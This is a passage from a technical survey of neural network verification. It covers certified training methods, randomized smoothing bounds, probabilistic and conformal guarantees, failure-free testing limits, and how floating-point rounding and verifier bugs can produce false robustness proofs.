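The mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. Training doesn't have to prove this, because a verifier checks the finished network separately. Another method, SABR, runs an attack first and then propagates intervals only through a small box around the input the attack finds. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the second.

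Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". In their method, AD-CERT, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The student is trained to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original, while the interval loss keeps the student's bounds tight. The usual adversarial loss always rewards a larger margin between class scores, whereas distillation sets a finite target. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 80% and another 10%, the student should score the first higher by log 8, or about 2.1.

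AD-CERT shows how much training affects verification when network size is fixed. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, the teacher classified 88.67% of the test images correctly, and 72.41% under a standard collection of attacks. But when Melis and colleagues tried to verify the teacher on the first ten images, none of the proofs finished within 1,000 seconds. Ten images are too few to estimate precisely how often the teacher can be verified, but the contrast with the student is large. The student classified 79.21% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 65.08%.

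Training for provability lowered the student's ordinary accuracy by about nine points, and by almost twenty points at 8/255. On handwritten digits, the loss was less than one point.

The parameter α controls this trade-off. Melis and colleagues tried eight values between 0.05 and 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, ordinary accuracy rose. The share of provably robust images also rose at first, because heavy use of the interval loss had reduced accuracy, but then dropped sharply as proofs became too hard.

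### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to choose an architecture whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whatever its weights are. Within a radius of ε, no score can then change by more than ε. The right class's score can fall by at most ε and another class's score can rise by at most ε, so a lead of more than 2ε proves robustness. At a radius of 8/255, a lead of 0.063 is enough. If rounding errors are ignored, the proof takes a single run of the network and needs no search.

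One way to get such a network is to limit the norm of every layer to 1, but this restricts the network more than necessary. In the example network, both layers have norm 2, so this method would divide the output by 4. The network's true constant is 2, so dividing by 2 would be enough. SortNet avoids some of this loss by using neurons that sort their inputs, which never increases the largest change.

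In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet had the highest share of provably robust CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 8/255, with 40.39% against 35.84% for the best ReLU network. The best ReLU network did better than SortNet on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 65.08% against 56.94%, and on TinyImageNet, with 28.19% against 18.18%.

### Certified accuracy when the verifier runs out of time

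Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at a stated radius. It depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the six MTL-IBP networks from Challenging Certified Training, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and the wide version has more neurons in each layer.

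| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

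Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. In total, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases. At 1,000 seconds each, these timeouts alone add up to about 35 days of computing.

The results at 2/255 don't show whether the ordinary CNN-7 or the wide version is more robust. The verifier proved robustness for 66.04% of images on the ordinary network and 60.28% on the wide one, but it timed out on others that may also be robust. If all the images that timed out were robust, the shares would rise to 72.62% and 74.61%, which would put the wide network ahead.

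If the same fraction of unsettled images were robust for both networks, the wide one would be more robust once that fraction exceeded 74%. The other two pairs are also undecided because their ranges overlap. At 8/255, for example, the range is 35.49% to 36.83% for the ordinary network and 34.60% to 35.92% for the wide one.

The ranking by certified accuracy is still useful to someone who needs a proof, because a network's robustness on an image is not guaranteed until it is proved. But a researcher who wants to know whether wider networks are more robust needs a faster verifier, or an attack that finds counterexamples among the images the verifier left undecided.

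### The best results of 2026

The table below gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. The third row repeats the results of the ordinary CNN-7 networks from Challenging Certified Training, and the other rows come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
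| MTL-IBP, earlier settings | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP, newer settings | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

The highest certified accuracies are 66.04% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 40.39% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 28.35% for TinyImageNet, from the wide network in the previous table. Even the best network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 leaves about a third of the test images without a guarantee, although this radius allows each colour value to change by less than 1%.

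At 2/255, MTL-IBP with newer settings beats AD-CERT on both measures, although Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT's certified accuracy as the best for ReLU networks. At 8/255, AD-CERT beats the best earlier ReLU result in their comparison by only 0.32 points, and its certified accuracy was 0.24 points lower when they trained it again with the same settings.

Small differences like these also depend on how carefully researchers tune each method. CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method, had a published certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255, but it reached 59.80% when Melis and colleagues trained it with their own teacher.

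Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't compare methods by one result each. A developer can usually trade some ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy by changing α and other settings, so a single result reflects that choice as well as the quality of the method. They propose comparing each method's Pareto front, the set of its results for which no other setting improves one measure without worsening the other. In the table, AD-CERT and the older version of MTL-IBP show such a trade-off at 8/255, since each is better on one measure.

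Kaulen and colleagues found these fronts with an automatic search that adjusted all settings together, including the learning rate, the training radius and the strength of the attack. Verifying every trial network completely would take too long, so the search used quick incomplete bounds to estimate certified accuracy. It often found settings that beat the published results on both measures, which suggests earlier studies had tuned their methods poorly.

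When all methods were tuned this way, recent progress looked smaller than earlier papers had claimed, especially at larger radii. The table shows a similar pattern at 8/255, where the best ReLU network's certified accuracy is only 0.56 points above that of plain interval training, although its standard accuracy is about five points higher. Kaulen and colleagues found no method that was best everywhere. Generally, SABR did better when the priority was standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP did better when it was certified accuracy.

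## Guarantees from random sampling

Random sampling only requires running the network, so it works on networks far too large for a verifier. Researchers use it to support three claims. Randomized smoothing shows that a modified classifier gives the same answer everywhere within some distance of an input. Probabilistic verification puts an upper bound on how often a network fails when its inputs come from a stated distribution. Failure-free testing puts an upper bound on a system's failure rate using trials with no failures. Only randomized smoothing protects against an adversary who looks for the worst input.

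### Classifying noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Formally:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + e) = c) is highest, where e ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise e adds to each input value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns the top class with probability at least p, and p is above ½, then g returns that class everywhere within this L2 distance of x:

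R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The theorem holds for any f, whatever its size or architecture.

The alarm from the earlier example sounds when the network's output is at least 0.2. At the input (0.3, 0), the output is 0.6. With σ = 0.2, the alarm sounds for about 89.7% of the noisy copies of this input, so R = 0.2 × 1.26, or about 0.25. The smoothed alarm therefore sounds everywhere within 0.25 of (0.3, 0), but the original alarm is silent at (0.09, 0), which is only 0.21 away. The guarantee applies to g, so an engineer who deploys f alone doesn't get it.

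### Why the radius holds

When an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by δ. With two classes, g's answer stays the same as long as f still returns the top class on more than half of the moved cloud. The proof uses only the fact that f returns the top class on a share p of the original cloud. Among all f that satisfy this, the worst case is the one whose top-class share falls the most when the cloud moves.

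That worst f returns the other class wherever the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one. For normal noise, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the cloud towards the boundary reduces the top class's share to:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is more than one half whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Since a classifier with this flat boundary could exist, no proof that uses only p can give a larger radius. Earlier proofs, based on differential privacy and information theory, gave smaller radii for the same p.

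### Estimating the probability

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then on 100,000 new copies to compute a lower confidence bound on p. It abstains if the bound is not above one half. In most of their experiments, the procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius for each input.

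Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same answer. The probability of this is p^100,000, so with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, this gives R = 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. That is the largest radius this many copies can establish, even if f returns the same class for every possible input. A radius of 5σ would require about 24 million copies that all agree.

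### The effect of dimension

An L2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. An L2 guarantee of radius R over d inputs implies an L∞ guarantee of radius R/√d, because the largest box that fits inside the L2 ball has that radius. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 3,072 inputs, an L2 radius of 1.9 gives an L∞ radius of about 8.8/255. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 inputs, it gives 1.25/255.

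*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that this decline also occurs with other kinds of noise. If the noise on each input is independent and has the same distribution, the largest L∞ radius that class probabilities alone can guarantee shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. The proof uses an attacker who raises every input by r and a classifier that depends only on the sum of the inputs. The attack raises the sum by rd, but noise with standard deviation σ spreads the sum by only σ√d, so an r of a few times σ/√d is enough to change the answer.

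For a family of distributions that includes normal and Laplace noise, Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter limit, where q is the probability of the second most likely class:

r ≤ (2σ/√d)·(√ln(1/(1 − p)) + √ln(1/q))

If all 100,000 copies agree and q is 1 − p, the limit is 12.4σ/√d, while normal noise gives 3.8σ/√d. Another distribution from the family could therefore make the radius at most about 3.3 times larger. Uniform noise between −b and b is much worse, because its L∞ radius is always below 2b/d. For CIFAR-10 with the same σ of 0.5, that radius is less than 0.15/255.

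These comparisons keep σ fixed, but Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels turns a 224 by 224 photograph into a 56 by 56 one and divides the standard deviation of the noise by 4. The larger version can therefore take four times the noise and still show the same content. Since √d is also four times as large, the L∞ radius stays the same. However, pixel values have a fixed range, and Kumar and colleagues warn that very large noise may make the smoothed classifier much less accurate.

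*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a limit on even the certified L2 radius, equal to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing roughly a share p of the noise. For normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ. This limit falls as the dimension grows only if the total length of the noise stays fixed.

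Choosing σ separately for each input doesn't solve the problem. An attacker who changes the input may then also change σ, and in high dimensions two noise distributions with slightly different σ overlap very little. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that an input-dependent σ can never give a larger radius than fixed noise with the same σ and p at that input.

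### Cost and results on ImageNet

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 500 test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They had trained the network on noisy images, which is simpler than training it for tight interval bounds. The table shows the result with the best σ for each radius.

| L2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
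|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds and was correct for 65% of the images. The procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the procedure abstain much more often by moving the input to a point where the top class barely has a majority.

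In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71%. They used an existing diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and certification almost ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 3 in the L1 norm (the sum of all absolute changes), the best certified accuracy in its comparison rises from 29.2% to 81.0%. The method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a valid lower bound on p, so these results are guarantees only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

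A smoothing certificate covers every perturbation within R, including one chosen by an attacker who knows everything about f. The engineer can compute a new certificate for each input, so the guarantee still holds if the kind of input changes. But a certificate only establishes that the answer is stable, and that answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy depends on the test images, so it could be much lower on other images.

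### The probability of failure

An engineer may also want to know how often the network fails on ordinary inputs. Measuring this requires a probability distribution for the inputs. The claim then has the form P(f(X) satisfies ψ) ≥ η, where X is an input drawn from that distribution, ψ is the condition on the output and η is the required probability.

With inputs drawn uniformly from the square, the faulty variant of the example network exceeds its limit of 2.5 with probability 7.03%. A single random test therefore misses the fault with probability 0.9297, and 42 tests have about a 95% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9297⁴² ≈ 0.953).

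If the limit were 3.999, the variant would fail only in a triangle at the corner (1, 1). A random test would land there with a probability of about 3 in 100 million, so finding a failure with 95% probability would take about 96 million tests. An attack that follows the network's slope reaches this corner in a few steps from any input with x₁ + x₂ above 0. A failure that random tests rarely hit can therefore still be easy to find. For an image with hundreds of pixels, random tests would practically never hit even a box half as wide as the input region in every direction.

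### Sampling rare failures

Rare-event methods estimate small probabilities with fewer runs by directing samples towards the failures. One of them, multilevel splitting, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For the limit of 3.999, the sampler first estimates how often the faulty variant's output exceeds 2.5, which is 7.03%. It then draws new samples only from the inputs that exceed 2.5 and estimates how often their outputs exceed 3.5, which is about 11%. The product of these shares is the probability of exceeding 3.5. Eight such stages are enough to reach 3.999, each with a probability of at least 7%. A thousand samples per stage make 8,000 in total, although drawing samples from a small region takes extra runs.

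The estimate can be badly wrong if failures lie in several separate places and the sampler finds only some of them. Cohen and colleagues decided not to use one such technique, published by Webb and colleagues in 2019, because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

### Branch and bound for probabilities

A verifier can also bound the probability by analysing the network. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem into cases on unstable neurons, as in exact verification, but adds up the probabilities of the cases. In each case, it encloses the output between two linear functions and calculates how likely each function is to satisfy the condition.

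For the faulty variant, suppose y ≤ 2.5 must hold with probability at least 90%. Let s = x₁ + x₂, the total that both neurons now receive. Without a split, the upper lines give y ≤ s + 2, which is at most 2.5 when s ≤ 0.5. This has probability 71.9%. After a split on neuron 1, the case where it is off contributes 50%. When it is on, y ≤ 1.5s + 1, which is at most 2.5 for s between 0 and 1 and contributes 37.5%. This raises the lower bound to 87.5%. Splitting on neuron 2 as well makes the formula exact and raises the bound to the true value, 92.97%, so the property holds.

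Wang and Tsiotras prove that this method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. In their experiments, however, they estimated the probabilities of the cases by sampling, because calculating them exactly can be slow with many inputs. The answers therefore have a confidence level, which was above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

BaB-prob was compared with PROVEN, which uses linear bounds without splitting, and PV, which splits the input region. The tools had 120 seconds to decide whether a network gives the required answer with at least 95% probability when small, normally distributed noise is added to its input. On a digit network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, BaB-prob decided every problem when it split neurons in layer order, while the other two each decided 23%. On text classifiers with 30 inputs, BaB-prob decided 99.8% with the better of its two splitting rules, and PV decided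 41.5%. But on the five-input ACAS Xu networks, PV decided 92% and BaB-prob at most 48%, which matches the advantage of input splitting in ordinary verification.

### Conformal inference

Conformal inference uses a sample of outputs to calculate a range that will contain most future outputs. Suppose an engineer runs the example network on m random inputs and sorts the outputs from R₁, the smallest, to R_m, the largest. For any position ℓ in this list, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, give the guarantee as:

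P[P(R_new ≤ R_ℓ) > 1 − ε] > 1 − F(1 − ε; ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ)

F is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution with the last two numbers as its parameters. The inner probability is the coverage, the share of new inputs whose output stays below the threshold. The outer probability is the confidence that the random sample gave a threshold with this coverage. If ℓ = m, the right-hand side becomes 1 − (1 − ε)^m. After 299 runs, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of random inputs give an output no higher than the largest seen so far.

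Hashemi and colleagues apply this to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. Separate guarantees for each pixel become useless in large images because their chances of failure can add up. With 10,000 pixels and a 0.01% chance of failure for each, the chance that at least one guarantee fails can reach 100%. Conformal inference avoids this by giving one score to the whole output.

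The simplest version encloses the outputs in a box, which is often far too large. Hashemi and colleagues instead enclose a set of sampled outputs in a convex shape and use conformal inference only to bound how far new outputs fall outside it. These distances are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the final set is tighter.

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe adding conformal inference to the verifier NNV for networks too large for exact analysis, such as those that segment lung X-rays. The computation it needs depends on how long the network takes to run, whatever its architecture. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV and its Python successor n2v both included this method in the 2026 competition. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proved if its search over sampled points finds no violation, a result its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound".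 A proof reported by these tools may therefore rest on samples.

Hashemi and colleagues call a pixel robust if its class stays the same under every allowed perturbation. But the conformal guarantee covers only a fraction 1 − ε of the perturbations that the sampling distribution produces, and an attacker can choose one from the rest.

### When the inputs change

These bounds on the probability of failure may not hold if real inputs follow a different distribution from the test inputs. Suppose the engineer tests the faulty variant on the whole square, but in operation both inputs always lie between 0.5 and 1. With the original limit of 2.5, the probability of failure rises from 7.03% to 87.5%.

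If the engineer can bound how much the distribution changes, a weaker guarantee remains. When no set of inputs becomes more than k times as likely, the probability of failure grows by a factor of at most k. In this example k is 16, because the inputs now lie in a sixteenth of the square. With the limit of 3.999, the probability of failure rises from about 3 in 100 million to about 50 in 100 million.

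Robust conformal inference widens the predicted range to allow for such changes, and *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) applies it to systems with random behaviour. The user still has to decide in advance how large a change to allow for.

### Failure-free testing

If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on p of about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give an upper limit of about 0.3%.

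Random sampling is useful for modest requirements, but safety-critical systems often need much lower failure rates. For catastrophic failures in airliners, the usual limit is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 34 years. If one failure occurred, the total flight time needed would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, and changing the software to fix the fault would restart the count.

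Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected testing several independently written versions to a lower standard and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would also take too much testing. The same problem applies to a group of neural networks, which may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data.

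A small network on its own can run this many trials. At one decision per second, 3 billion hours amount to about 10¹³ decisions. Jia and Rinard's network ran about a million times per second on one processor core, so a thousand cores would finish in about three hours. But the simulated inputs would have to match real flights closely enough to include situations that occur once in a billion hours, and to include them at the right frequency. Flight records cover too few hours to confirm this.

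Trials without a failure also give no protection against an adversary, who can search for the inputs that the trials missed. If the system moves to new conditions, the 3/n limit no longer applies unless someone can show that the old trials represent the new conditions.

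## Whether the proof holds for the network that runs

A formal proof about a neural network usually treats the network as a function on exact real numbers. When the network runs, it rounds almost every result it computes, so it may violate a property that the exact function satisfies. A bug in the verifier can also produce a "proof" of something false.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent and 23 for its digits, which gives a precision of about seven decimal places. Near 10⁸, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart. A computer can't store 10⁸ + 1 in this format and rounds it to 10⁸, so the order of a sum changes its result:

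(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic both lines give 1, but the same thing happens with numbers around 9 × 10¹⁵.

A neuron may add thousands of products, and the software determines the order. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and computes them at the same time. How it splits the sum can depend on the chip, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. On some systems the order even varies from one run to the next.

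Rounding error is too small to matter for the example network and its limit of 2.5. The network multiplies only by 1 and −1, which is exact, and performs three additions with results no larger than about 2. Each addition is off by at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the total error stays below 4 × 10⁻⁷, far less than the margin of 0.5. Rounding is more likely to matter in an image classifier, which adds far more terms, often with a much smaller margin.

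### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. When the order of addition can vary, one input may have several possible outputs, and the property has to hold for all of them.

Careful verifiers use outward rounding, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval always contains the exact result, but it may not contain the deployed network's result. Suppose that, in 32-bit floating point, the verifier computes (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 and the network computes (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸. The verifier doesn't need to round, so its interval contains only 1, but the network rounds 10⁸ + 1 to 10⁸ and outputs 0. If the verifier follows the network's order, it bounds 10⁸ + 1 between 10⁸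 and 10⁸ + 8. Subtracting 10⁸ then gives an interval from 0 to 8, which contains both results.

Szász and colleagues prove that if the network always adds in one known order, outward-rounded intervals that follow this order are practically sound. They also prove that if the network may add in any order, some choice of order and inputs makes the verifier's interval miss a possible output. A verifier could search for the order that gives the lowest result, but they suspect that finding it is NP-hard, and adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always work. Zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN have the same weakness, because for a plain sum of constants they work much like interval arithmetic. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, since it would still describe the exact function.

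### Networks that change with the machine

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues modified a digit-recognition network that others had trained to be robust. They added a small mechanism that changes the network's answers only under a particular numerical precision or order of addition. The modified networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when the mechanism was inactive and 0.11% when it was active.

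The order-dependent networks ran in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two types of processor and batches of one or ten images. With the same library and graphics processor, one of these networks got 0.11% of the images right in batches of one and 98.11% in batches of ten.

They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. A practically sound verifier should have proved none of the images robust.

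| What activates the mechanism | Configurations that reported false proofs |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 10 of 10 |

The four configurations that passed the harder test may have passed by luck, for example because their intervals happened to be wide enough. The last row is weaker evidence than the first, since none of the eight environments activated that network's mechanism. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure, because engineers can rarely list every order that a complex system might use.

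Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a mechanism, so the result matters most when the weights come from an untrusted supplier. Unmodified networks can also be affected when an input lies close to a decision boundary. Szász and colleagues cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), who produced misclassified inputs just by changing the order of operations.

Two groups had found related weaknesses in 2021. Jia and Rinard's attack worked when the verifier and the deployed network used different precisions. Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploited rounding errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. When Szász and colleagues retested that network, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use numerical optimisation, still gave wrong results, but DeepPoly, DeepZ and the CROWN-based tools they could test did not.

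### Fixing the environment

The most direct remedy is to make the deployed network deterministic and give the verifier its exact precision, rounding rule and order of addition. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need assumptions of this kind, although they don't offer such a verifier. A proof made this way applies to only one configuration. A new library version or a different batch size can change the order of addition, so the engineer has to check the proof again after either change.

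Few developers claim that their tools are even theoretically sound on every processor. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers described their verifier as sound under floating-point arithmetic. In the 2026 report, they made this claim only for CPUs. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU that year, so the claim may not cover all of its proofs.

### Verifying a network of integers

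Many devices run quantized networks, which store weights and intermediate values as small integers. Integer addition is exact unless it overflows, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which works this way, as another way to achieve practical soundness.

Suppose the example network receives its inputs in steps of 1/64, stored as integers from −64 to 64. On this scale, the limit of 2.5 becomes 160 and the largest output, 2, becomes 128. Each input has 129 possible values, so a program can test all 16,641 combinations. But if the first neuron's total is stored as an 8-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 127, it will overflow at the corner (1, 1). The total of 128 would wrap round to −128, ReLU would return 0, and the network would output 0 instead of 2. A proof for a quantized network therefore has to either rule out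 overflow or model it.

The proof also has to use the quantized weights. Suppose both weights on x₁ are 1.1 and the limit is 2.2, which the network just meets. Rounding the weights to the nearest eighth makes them 1.125 and raises the maximum to 2.25. A proof for the original network does not apply to the quantized one unless it covers the change in the weights.

Coarse quantization can make a network harder to verify. The traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition store nearly all their parameters as −1 or 1, and their activation function outputs only the sign of its input. A tiny change across zero makes that output jump by 2, so the verifier's bounds quickly become loose. In Ladner and colleagues' results, α,β-CROWN refuted the most properties in this set but still left nine of the 45 undecided.

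### Requiring a margin

An engineer who can't control the order of addition can require a margin larger than any possible rounding error. For a sum of n terms t₁ to tₙ, standard error analysis gives, apart from much smaller terms:

error ≤ (n − 1)·u·(|t₁| + … + |tₙ|)

Here u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. The bound holds whatever the order of addition. For the sum of 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸, the bound is about 24, though the actual error is at most 1. For a neuron that adds 1,000 products, each at most 1 in magnitude, the bound is about 0.06. The engineer then has to carry these errors through the remaining layers, as a verifier does with any other uncertainty.

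The method is safe but overestimates the error, and in a deep network the total error bound can easily exceed the margin. If large terms cancel, the bound becomes very large and the proof fails, but the engineer then knows where to look. The value of u must match the lowest precision the hardware uses at any step.

### False proofs from faulty verifiers

False proofs are harder to notice than false counterexamples, which can be exposed by running the network once. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer set, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later found the result unsound and traced the error to the way Marabou used an external solver.

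Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by building problems whose answers they knew. They picked a random input near the edge of each region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network classify inputs correctly everywhere else that an attack searched. Half the problems had no planted counterexample, so developers couldn't assume that every property was false.

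The two goals conflict because each new round of adversarial training tends to undo the previous one. Training became stable enough when it used the attacks from the latest 300 rounds together. The researchers then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and a second collection of attacks, and discarded every planted counterexample that these attacks found. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. In one network with a radius of 0.5, the average distance from a counterexample to a correctly classified input was only 0.00026, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

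Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" ten false properties of networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of values with its mean. Both tools relied on the auto_LiRPA library, whose bounds for this layer were valid only if neighbouring patches did not overlap. The patches overlapped in these networks, so the library returned wrong bounds, without a warning. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.

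The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29 false proofs, on a network with tanh and on two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to the solver Gurobi, but nobody established the cause. Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs from PyRAT or Marabou's 2024 version, but neither could handle the transformers.

Engineers commonly check a result with a second verifier, but this gives independent evidence only if the second verifier computes its bounds with different code. Because of the pooling error, an engineer who checked α,β-CROWN's answer with NeuralSAT would have seen both tools agree on a false result.

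A verifier can also test its own bounds. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within the bounds it calculated. This can expose a wrong bound even when the property is true. But samples can miss errors, and ACT still received ten penalties in the 2026 competition.

### Penalties in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect answers and missing counterexamples together. These are the totals for the regular track:

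| Verifier | Penalised answers | Problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 in safeNLP, the rest in 16 other sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 in three other sets |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in a set on distorted digits, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

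The other five verifiers had no penalties. Agate's total is weak evidence about its proofs, because its developer, David Shriver, traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for output, which he has since fixed. Agate received no credit for counterexamples, but it proved 254 properties. SobolBox reports proofs based on samples, so occasional errors are expected. The competition's report does not establish the causes of the other penalties, and NeuralSAT's 94 penalties may not all be for false proofs. They make up about 3.4% of its scored answers, and without them it would have finished third.

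Two of the problem sets exist mainly to test verifiers. SAT ReLU translates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logic formulas into networks, so the right answers are known in advance. The competition's SoundnessBench has 60 problems, and its counterexamples are no longer well hidden from the best tools, since α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The α,β-CROWN team contributed this set, yet the tool received its only penalty on it. The 2026 version uses only common layers such as convolutions and ReLU, so a verifier could pass it and still handle average pooling or attention incorrectly.

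### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes some counterexamples ambiguous. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the property. The example network satisfies y ≤ 2 exactly, and its output at (1, 0) is 2. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, that input would count as a counterexample, because 2 is greater than 1.9999. One verifier could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

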